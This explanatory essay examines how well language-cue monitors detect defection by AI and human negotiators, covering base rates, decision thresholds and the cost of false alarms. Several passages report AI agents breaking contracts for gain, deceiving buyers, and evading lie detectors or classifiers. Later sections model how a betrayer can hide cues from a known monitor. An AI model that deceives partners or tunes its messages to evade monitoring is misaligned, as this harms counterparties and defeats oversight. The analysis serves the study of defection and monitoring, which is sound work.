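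An independent auditor could also examine an agent before a company uses it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how much access such an audit would require, using lie detection as a case study. Each higher level of access adds activations from another depth of the model. An audit could show a partner how often an agent lies in tests, but the partner would still need evidence about incentives to judge whether the agent is likely to break a particular agreement.

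## What an alarm is worth when defections are rare

A negotiator's best response to an alarm depends on how common defection is, as well as on how good the monitor is.

Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 57% of defecting partners and 57% of loyal ones. This is the accuracy of Niculae and colleagues' program, though assuming it is equally good with both groups is a simplification. If 5% of partners defect, 1,000 negotiations include 50 defectors and 950 loyal partners:

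correct alarms = 0.57 × 50 = 28.5

false alarms = 0.43 × 950 = 408.5

precision = 28.5 / (28.5 + 408.5) = 6.5%

The table repeats the calculation for two other base rates.

| Partners who defect | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of defection after an alarm | Chance of defection without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 409 | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| 14% | 80 | 370 | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 285 | 215 | 57% | 43% |

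In the Diplomacy games with labelled lies, about 5% of messages were lies, and 14% of the seasons in the 2015 timing test came just before a betrayal. The 50% row resembles the matched sample in which half of the friendships ended in betrayal, and it makes the monitor look far more useful than it would be in most real negotiations.

Even when half of all partners defect, the monitor adds little. Anyone with much to lose should be careful at that rate even without an alarm. The risk is 57% after an alarm and 43% otherwise, and few people would hand over their money at the lower risk but refuse at the higher one.

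When defections are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more defectors. At a 5% base rate, if a monitor caught every defector but still flagged 43% of loyal partners, only 11% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 57% of defectors but flagged just 5% of loyal partners, 38% would be correct. CTRL-D, the incentive-based detector in *Should I Trust You?*, caught only 24% of lies but flagged just one of 920 honest messages. If 5% of messages were lies, it would give about 12 correct alarms and one false alarm per 1,000 messages, although its false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

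The same arithmetic applies to polygraph tests. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test that catches half of all deceptive people. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are deceptive, compared with 0.4% among security staff, of whom one in 1,000 is a serious risk. The report also warns that passing such a test can create a false sense of security. In the example above, the risk falls only from 5% to 3.8% when there is no alarm.

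### The base rate for AI agents

The base rate of defection among AI negotiators may depend largely on their instructions. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol carry out supplier contracts over 11 simulated weeks. The other party was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first. When the prompt told the models only to maximise their own payoff, they broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the researchers told the models not to break the contract first or gave them incentives such as future dealings.

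An alarm from the 57% monitor would mean a 4% chance of defection at the lowest of these rates and a 92% chance at the highest. A buyer who can't see the supplier's prompt may not know which is closer to the truth.

These rates include all breaches, some of which were probably not deliberate. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and Zimmermann classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers'. The researchers wrote the contracts for this part of the study and allowed no messages afterwards, so the results provide no evidence about language cues.

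### When to act on an alarm

Whether to act also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the partner will defect. Let C be the cost of guarding against a partner who turns out to be loyal, and L the loss that guarding avoids if the partner defects. Guarding is worthwhile on average if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold for p:

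p > C / (C + L)

The same condition can be written as L / C > (1 − p) / p, which is easier to use when L and C are hard to put into figures. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) recommends this form to doctors. In one of its cases, a woman without symptoms has bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics make sense only if wrongly withholding them would be more than about 16 times as bad as wrongly giving them. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it would be, and recommend waiting.

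An alarm with a precision of 6.5% leads to a similar answer:

L / C > 0.935 / 0.065 ≈ 14

Guarding is worthwhile only if the loss it avoids is more than about 14 times its cost. If an inspection costs $1,000, it has to prevent a loss of more than about $14,000.

This doesn't yet show that the monitor is useful, because some precautions are worth taking without it. At a 5% base rate, a buyer with no monitor should guard if L is more than 19 times C. If the monitor raises no alarm, the threshold rises to about 25 times C. The monitor therefore changes the decision only if L is between about 14 and 25 times C. Below that range the buyer should ignore the alarms, and above it the buyer should always guard.

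The monitor is most valuable when L is 19 times C. At that ratio, a buyer without a monitor would do equally well guarding against everybody or nobody. Acting on the monitor's alarms would save 541.5C (28.5 × 19C) and cost 408.5C, a net gain of 133C per 1,000 negotiations. A perfect monitor would gain 950C, so this one provides 14% of the possible benefit.

### Why false alarms are expensive

A spam filter can make many mistakes without doing much damage, because the recipient can retrieve a wrongly flagged message from the spam folder and the sender usually never finds out. A negotiating partner, however, will often notice a precaution and respond to it.

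In Diplomacy, for example, Italy might move an army to the Austrian border after a false alarm. Austria can't tell whether Italy is defending itself or preparing to attack, so it may strike first. A commenter on *Detecting Betrayal in Diplomacy Games* (Schneier, 2015) made a similar point about the 57% result, that players who acted on the false alarms would end up betraying allies who had no intention of betraying them. If Austria does attack, a defection will have followed the alarm, and the monitor will appear to have been right.

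Cooperation can collapse even if nobody wants to cheat. In the stag hunt, the game used in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a joint project succeeds only if enough players take part, and anyone who joins a failed project does worse than if they had stayed out. A player who wrongly believes the others will defect therefore has good reason to withdraw.

The cost of guarding should include this risk. Suppose the $1,000 inspection offends one honest supplier in ten enough to end a relationship worth $50,000 to the buyer. Inspecting an honest supplier then costs $6,000 on average. If an alarm means a 6.5% chance of defection, the inspection has to prevent a loss of about $86,000 to be worthwhile.

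Repeated monitoring makes false accusations more likely. If the 57% monitor checked a loyal partner at five stages and its errors were independent, the partner would have a 6% chance of avoiding a false alarm. Waiting for several alarms would help, but the monitor is so weak that it would take eleven in a row to raise the probability of defection from 5% to more than half. That count also assumes independent errors, and one harmless writing habit might cause all eleven alarms.

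Experiments with people suggest that mistaken punishment is harmful. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) let players in a public goods game punish one another, with uncertain effects. As the uncertainty increased, players contributed less and punished more, and their gains were 45% lower than in a version without uncertainty. In *Judicial error and cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) found that punishing people who had contributed undermined cooperation about as much as leaving free riders unpunished.

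Requiring several players to agree before punishing anyone may not solve the problem. This rule should protect cooperators from being punished by mistake, but *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) found that it did not increase cooperation. There is better support for waiting before retaliating. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed players' choices. It found that successful players did not retaliate after a first defection when the game gave both sides enough reason to cooperate.

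### How a lie detector affects accusations

A monitor may also make people more willing to accuse others. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend. They trained a text classifier on 1,536 of these statements. It correctly classified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements, an overall accuracy of 67%.

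Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer and knew that half of the statements were lies. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers randomly divided the judges into four groups.

| Group | Share who accused the writer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Everyone saw the algorithm's prediction | 30% | 56% |
| Judges could buy the prediction for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |
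| Judges could ask to buy it, but never received it | 23% | 48% |

About a third of judges bought the prediction when they could, and 58% of these buyers accused the writer of lying. Among buyers who were told the text was a lie, 85% made an accusation. Among judges who were shown the prediction without choosing to see it, only 40% made an accusation when it predicted a lie.

The buyers don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. In the group that never received the prediction, 28% of those who asked for it accused the writer, compared with 21% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Receiving the prediction seems to have made most of the difference. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that it may have let people shift responsibility for the accusation to the algorithm.

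This could lead to many false accusations where lies are rare. If 5% of statements were lies, the algorithm would flag about 40 lies and 447 truthful statements per 1,000. If people accused the writer after 85% of these flags, they would accuse about 34 liars and 380 honest people. They might accuse less often if they knew how rare lies were, or if they had a relationship to lose, which the judges in the experiment did not. But a company that pays for a monitor is more like the people who bought the prediction than those who saw it without asking.

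People and AI models can also underuse warnings. Viewers of *Golden Balls* did so when the warning came late, as did the weaker AI buyers in the used-car experiment. A company could avoid both problems by deciding before the negotiation how it will respond to an alarm.

### Responses short of breaking off

The best response to a weak alarm is usually an inexpensive precaution. Suppose a buyer is about to pay a new supplier $100,000 in advance, and 5% of such suppliers default. The costs and benefits below are invented, and each row covers one precaution used alone.

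| Precaution | Cost if the supplier is loyal (C) | Loss avoided if it defects (L) | L ÷ C | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof of stock | $50 | $3,000 | 60 | Always |
| Pay in five stages | $2,000 | $80,000 | 40 | Always |
| Require a deposit | $3,000 | $50,000 | 17 | Only after an alarm |
| Cancel and buy elsewhere | $15,000 | $100,000 | 7 | Never |

The alarm changes only the decision about the deposit. Questions and staged payments are worthwhile whether or not there is an alarm, and cancelling isn't worthwhile even after one. Applying a precaution to every supplier also avoids accusing anyone.

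*Should I Trust You?* recommends using alarms to create "friction", a pause in which a person can question a suspicious proposal, but it doesn't test this in live games. What the person asks probably matters, since contestants broke many of the promises that the Dutch game show host asked them to make. The person would learn more from a stock record or shipping number than from another promise.

Splitting a deal into smaller stages limits the damage from a defection, but a party can still gain by defecting at the end. The contracts in Sajja and Zimmermann's study alternated between payments and deliveries. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol met its obligations in 83% of turns before any breach by the supplier, yet it broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by keeping the last payment once it had all the goods. A supplier that expected this wouldn't need a monitor to identify when the risk was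 highest. It could make the final payment small or ask a third party to hold the money from the start.

Deposits and penalties reduce the gain from defecting. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested automatic enforcement in a board game where two copies of a model needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Without a contract, a player could promise chips for a partner's later move and then not hand them over. On average, the six models failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. Under an enforceable contract, the software transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player who did not have them scored zero.

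| When both players needed help | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract that software enforced | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language that a model interpreted | 46% |

The ordinary-language contract did worse than no contract, apparently because players relied on it too much and made too few further trades. When only one player needed help, even the software contract brought no clear benefit to the stronger player, who would have little reason to sign, though it raised the weaker player's score by 68%. The models were also older, and software can't enforce a delivery of steel as easily as a transfer of chips.

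### Punishing breaches in Diplomacy

A negotiator can also respond only after a partner breaks an agreement. This gives no protection against the first breach, but it avoids most false accusations. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested this strategy with Diplomacy agents that agreed on their next moves in a formal code instead of English.

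Agents that broke these contracts whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them. Kramár and colleagues gave the honest agents two defences. Some stopped negotiating with any player who had broken a contract with them. Others punished that player for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the offender's. Ending negotiations greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts and sometimes eliminated it. Punishment worked better, and when most players used it, the contract breakers won less often than the agents that punished them.

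The researchers next optimised a contract breaker to play against six punishing agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. The best version honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than its opponents. It broke contracts late, on average around turn 82 of 101 in one version of the game, and won about 53% of the games in which it broke one.

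This agent would be very hard for a language monitor to catch. If it broke 0.2% of its contracts, the 57% monitor would give about one correct alarm and 429 false ones per 1,000 contracts. The two conditions that triggered its breaches would be much more useful warning signs, and a partner could estimate both from the board.

An agent that uses its moves to punish an offender has fewer left for winning, so it may do better by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was therefore not completely stable, and suggest that repeated games or reputations might help. Their agents punished only breaches they could verify from the orders. If they had acted on the 57% monitor's alarms instead, they would have punished 43% of loyal partners the first time the monitor judged them.

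## Whether the cues would survive a negotiator that knows it is being read

The Diplomacy players in Niculae and colleagues' study had to fool one another, but they had no reason to think that a program would read their messages. An AI negotiator or its owner may know that the other side uses a monitor, and even which cues the monitor tracks. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, asking what a listener can learn from someone who chooses every word for their own advantage.

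### When costless messages carry information

Most messages in a negotiation are cheap talk, but they can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One needs high ability, and the other suits someone with low ability. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her answer.

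Most negotiations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can still reveal a range, though not an exact figure. Suppose a supplier can make anywhere from 0 to 100 units a week, with every figure equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly what the supplier can make, while the supplier wants an order 5 units larger. Each does worse the further the order is from its own ideal.

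An exact figure is not credible here, because the supplier would add 5 units, the buyer would subtract 5, and the supplier would then add more. But the supplier can credibly say whether its capacity is above or below 40. The buyer's best order is then the middle of the stated range, which is 20 for "below" and 70 for "above". A supplier that can make exactly 40 wants an order of 45, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other. Suppliers with less capacity prefer the order of 20 and those with more prefer 70, so they all tell the truth.

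If the supplier wants b more units than the buyer does, the cutoff x has to satisfy:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (100 + x)/2]

x = 50 − 2b

The cutoff is 40 when b = 5 and falls to 0 when b = 25, at which point nothing the supplier says about its capacity is credible.

Promises raise a further difficulty because the speaker controls whether they come true. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to follow through. When two friends want to eat together, "I'm going to the Italian place" passes both tests.

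A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is not self-committing, because the speaker does better by defecting even if the partner believes the promise. Nor is it self-signalling, because the speaker wants the partner to cooperate either way. Future business can make the promise self-committing, because keeping the deal may then be the best response to a partner who also keeps it. It still isn't self-signalling, since a supplier that plans to default wants the buyer's trust as much as an honest one does.

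Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less than this theory predicts, as the voluntary promises on the Dutch game show illustrate. Small language models also respond to talk that should have no effect under the theory. In all four games that Lorè and colleagues studied, including the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points. The theory better fits a ruthless speaker such as Tirapongprasert and colleagues' deceptive agent, whose messages revealed almost nothing about its next move.

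### A cue that betrayers can suppress

Cheap-talk theory is about what people choose to say, but a cue such as excessive cheerfulness is useful because writers produce it unintentionally. A small model shows what happens once writers can control the cue.

Suppose a cue appears in 60% of messages from disloyal partners and 40% of messages from loyal ones, and the recipient guards against betrayal whenever the cue appears. A betrayal is worth 10 to the disloyal partner if the recipient is unguarded and nothing otherwise.

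| How the betrayer writes | Chance that the victim is unguarded | Average gain from betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally | 40% | 4 |
| With the cue as rare as in loyal messages | 60% | 6 |

A betrayer gains 2 by showing the cue as often as loyal negotiators do, so this is worthwhile if it loses less than 2 by doing so. If every betrayer does this, the cue becomes equally common in both groups and cannot be used to tell them apart.

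More generally, let d and l be the rates of the cue in disloyal and loyal messages, V the value of an unguarded betrayal, and a the share of alarms that the recipient acts on:

gain from suppressing the cue = a × (d − l) × V = 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 10 = 2

The cue therefore survives if suppressing it would lower the betrayer's payoff by more than 2, if betrayers don't know about the monitor, or if nobody acts on its alarms. In the last case the monitor is useless. Secrecy may not last either, because a negotiator who demands a deposit after every cheerful email will eventually reveal that there is a monitor.

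The formula also shows that betrayers have the most reason to suppress a cue when it is strong and the stakes are high, which is when a victim most needs the cue. Suppressing it would be worth $14,000 to a supplier planning a $100,000 default, even if the monitor flags only 57% of disloyal partners and also flags 43% of loyal ones.

The cue may not disappear completely. Suppose 50 partners in 1,000 are disloyal, and guarding costs the recipient 1 if the partner is loyal and saves 15 if not. Guarding whenever the cue appears then has these net benefits:

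if betrayers write naturally: 30 × 15 − 380 × 1 = 70

if all betrayers match the loyal rate: 20 × 15 − 380 × 1 = −80

In the second case the recipient should ignore the cue, but then betrayers no longer need to suppress it. The two sides reach a balance when about 51% of betrayers' messages contain the cue. If suppressing it lowers a betrayer's payoff by 1, the recipient then acts on half of the alarms. A researcher with enough data would still find a difference between loyal partners and betrayers, but the recipient would gain nothing by acting on it.

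Niculae and colleagues argued that a reliable recipe for avoiding betrayal would make betrayal rare. Under the model, betrayals could instead continue and the recipe could stop working. This is more likely if betrayers find it easier to change how they write than to stop betraying.

### What suppression costs people and language models

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) gives three reasons why lying can have a downside for the speaker even when sending a message has none. Someone may check the statement later and punish the liar, falsifying information may take work, and many people dislike lying. Without that downside, his model reduces to cheap talk. As the downside grows, speakers come closer to telling the truth.

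When lying carries a moderate penalty, speakers exaggerate and listeners discount what they say, so anyone who told the plain truth would seem worse than they are. Monitoring could put similar pressure on honest negotiators. If cheerful messages set off alarms, loyal partners also have a reason to sound less cheerful, and a monitor trained on their old messages would become outdated even if no betrayer tried to fool it.

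People can't control every sign of dishonesty. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, notes that a blush may expose a lie, but people known to blush have an advantage when others need to trust them. Writing gives a liar more time for self-control, and practice may help too. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* reports that people who consider themselves good liars embed their lies in truthful information, which could make content cues less reliable.

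A language model can easily change the tone of a message. It doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and its owner can ask for any style. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model can also rewrite deceptive statements so that a classifier accepts them, although these were personal stories, not negotiating messages.

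Hiding a cue could still hurt the betrayer if the cue is a by-product of something it needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in the MIT competition, so an agent that sounded colder to avoid alarms might reach fewer. An agent that stopped hedging would have to make definite claims, which its partner could check.

Cues in the victim's messages may also last longer, because the betrayer can't edit them. In the Diplomacy forecasts, an attack was more likely when the victim did most of the planning. But a betrayer could hide this imbalance by continuing to discuss plans for next year, which takes a person time and effort but could be easy for a language model.

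Private reasoning may be harder to disguise than messages. Coffey and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, though newer models may be better at it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that using a lie detector in training can produce either a more honest model or one that evades the detector.

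### How writers respond to monitoring

Some companies have changed their wording when they expected machines to read it. Cao's *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* examines corporate filings, which investors increasingly read with software. In 2011, two researchers published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became a standard tool for measuring the tone of filings. Firms that expected many machine readers began to avoid those words only after the list came out. The paper reports no such change for the negative words in an older Harvard dictionary, which suggests that firms were responding to the new list in particular.

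As the suppression model predicts, the change was also larger in firms that gained more from a favourable tone, such as those that needed outside finance, and in firms that risked less by adjusting it. The firms were managing their image and had not broken any agreement, but publishing a list of cues to defection would probably prompt a similar response.

A negotiator could also respond to a monitor by lying more often. Min and Ederer (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* how this could cancel out the benefit of a weak lie detector. Samad and Rentschler tested the idea with a game in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The sender commits to a rule for how often to lie, then sees which ball is drawn and reports a colour to the receiver. The receiver, who also sees the rule, guesses the ball's colour. The sender earns $2 if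 the guess is red, and the receiver earns $2 if it is correct. A program flags some lies and never flags a true statement.

Without the program, the sender does best by calling half of the blue balls red. Blue balls are twice as common as red ones, so half of all "red" reports are then true, just enough for a rational receiver to act on them. If the program flags half of the lies, the sender can call every blue ball red, and half of the unflagged "red" reports are still true. In both cases the receiver is right two thirds of the time, no better than if it guessed blue every time, so the program helps only if it catches more than half of the lies.

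Contrary to the theory, the 240 students in the experiment lied about as often whether the program flagged none, a quarter, half or three quarters of their lies, so flagging helped the receivers. Samad and Rentschler think an aversion to lying could explain this. An AI agent told to maximise its profit might behave more as the theory predicts, though nobody appears to have tested one in this game. The program was also much better than any monitor based on language cues, because it never accused an honest sender.

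In the model in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, a lie that gets past the detector is more persuasive than it would be if there were no detector. Improving a detector that catches few lies can therefore lead to more lying.

### When the seller knew about the monitor

Coffey and colleagues directly tested whether an AI negotiator behaves differently when it is told it may be monitored. They repeated their used-car negotiations with one pair of models, but told the seller that a third party might read its messages and private reasoning in real time.

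| In 100 negotiations | Seller unaware of the monitor | Seller aware of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 59 | 44 |
| Negotiations without a deal | 41 | 56 |
| Alarms | 103 | 109 |

Coffey and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the drop in deals, so the drop is probably real but could be luck. Chance could easily produce the small rise in alarms.

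Knowing about the monitor did not noticeably deter sellers from concealing the car's fault, and it did not help them avoid alarms. The main effect seems to have been fewer sales. Some sellers abandoned their instructions and admitted to lying when they couldn't find another way to close the deal.

The test leaves several possibilities open. The researchers had ordered the seller to hide the fault, so it had little freedom to become honest. They counted only the concealment that the monitor caught, so the test can't show whether the amount it missed changed. The seller also had only one negotiation to react. The greater threat to a cue is an owner whose agent negotiates thousands of deals, because the owner could see which messages lead to trouble and change the agent's instructions.

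### Evidence that is harder to fake

Some signals still work when everyone knows about them, because imitating them would leave the imitator worse off. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found such a signal in data from millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Buyers seem to take a round price as a sign that the seller is in a hurry. Patient sellers could use round prices too, but they would get lower offers.

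A monitor for defection needs a signal that is easy for loyal partners to send and hard for disloyal ones to fake. Specific, checkable statements come fairly close. Liars want to give enough detail to be convincing, but every checkable detail might expose them. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers, by 0.42 standard deviations. If half of the speakers were lying, a judge who used only this cue would be right about 58% of the time.

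That is still weak, but this cue improves when speakers know about it. The gap between truth tellers and liars widens when interviewers ask for details they can check, because truth tellers can add more of them. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* likewise notes that explaining the method to interviewees makes it more accurate. A buyer could similarly ask a supplier for the factory, the carrier and the booking number for a delivery, though these studies were mostly about accounts of past events.

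Checkable details discourage lying only if somebody sometimes checks them, so a supplier's precision is a poor sign of honesty if the buyer never does. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) presents a model in which speakers with the best news make precise, true claims, those with the worst news imitate them, and the listener inspects some of these claims at random. Speakers in the middle make vague claims that the listener never inspects, so a vague supplier may be more reliable than some of the precise ones.

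Past conduct is also hard to fake, because a partner can build a record of cooperation only by cooperating. In the Diplomacy games, long friendships were less likely to end than short ones. But a betrayer may find it worthwhile to build such a record if the last deal is large enough, as Kramár and colleagues' most successful contract breaker did. A company can also replace an AI agent's model or instructions overnight while the agent keeps its name and record, so the company's record is more informative than the agent's.

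A deposit costs a loyal partner only the temporary use of the money, but a disloyal partner expects to lose it. In the suppression model, a betrayer who matches the loyal rate still gains 6 on average, so a deposit of more than 6 would make betrayal unprofitable however well the betrayer writes. Willingness to pay the deposit is also some evidence of loyalty, though some honest partners will refuse because they can't spare the cash. Someone must also be able to establish that a breach took place, which is easier for a missing delivery than for poor workmanship.

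### What a monitor can still do

A monitor can reduce betrayal even after betrayers have learned to hide the cue. In the model, a betrayer gains 10 if the victim takes no precautions. If the victim still guards whenever the cue appears, a betrayer who gives up 1 to suppress it gains only 5. Someone who could gain 7 by dealing honestly would therefore betray a victim who takes no precautions but cooperate with one who monitors the cue.

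Most of this reduction does not come from reading messages, however. Once the cue is equally common in both groups, guarding whenever it appears is the same as guarding against 40% of partners at random. A lottery would protect the victim equally well and be easier to explain to an honest supplier who asks why they need an inspection. The monitor itself adds the 1 that betrayers lose by suppressing the cue, and for a language model that loss could be close to zero.

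People might also overestimate how well a monitor detects lies. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More*, paid participants to lie in video messages about news events. Most of those who had to persuade their audience told the truth anyway, because they wrongly thought the truth would be more believable. A monitor could strengthen that belief and deter some lies it would never have caught. Deterrence works only if people know about the monitor, but knowing about it also gives determined betrayers a reason to change how they write, so a company has to choose between deterrence and secrecy.

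A monitor is more likely to catch defections that the agent did not plan in advance. An agent that makes a promise it expects to keep has no reason to disguise anything at that point. If it later drops the promise, as Cicero sometimes did, its messages may reveal the change before it starts to hide it, if it ever does.

Some agents also make promises they could never have kept. If a supplier's agent agrees to deliver 400 units in a week when the factory can make only 300, an honest supplier wants to discover the mistake as much as the buyer does. The supplier then has no reason to mislead anyone, like Sally when she would be miserable in the wrong job. It could give the monitor its production figures, and an alarm would let both sides correct the order before either lost money.
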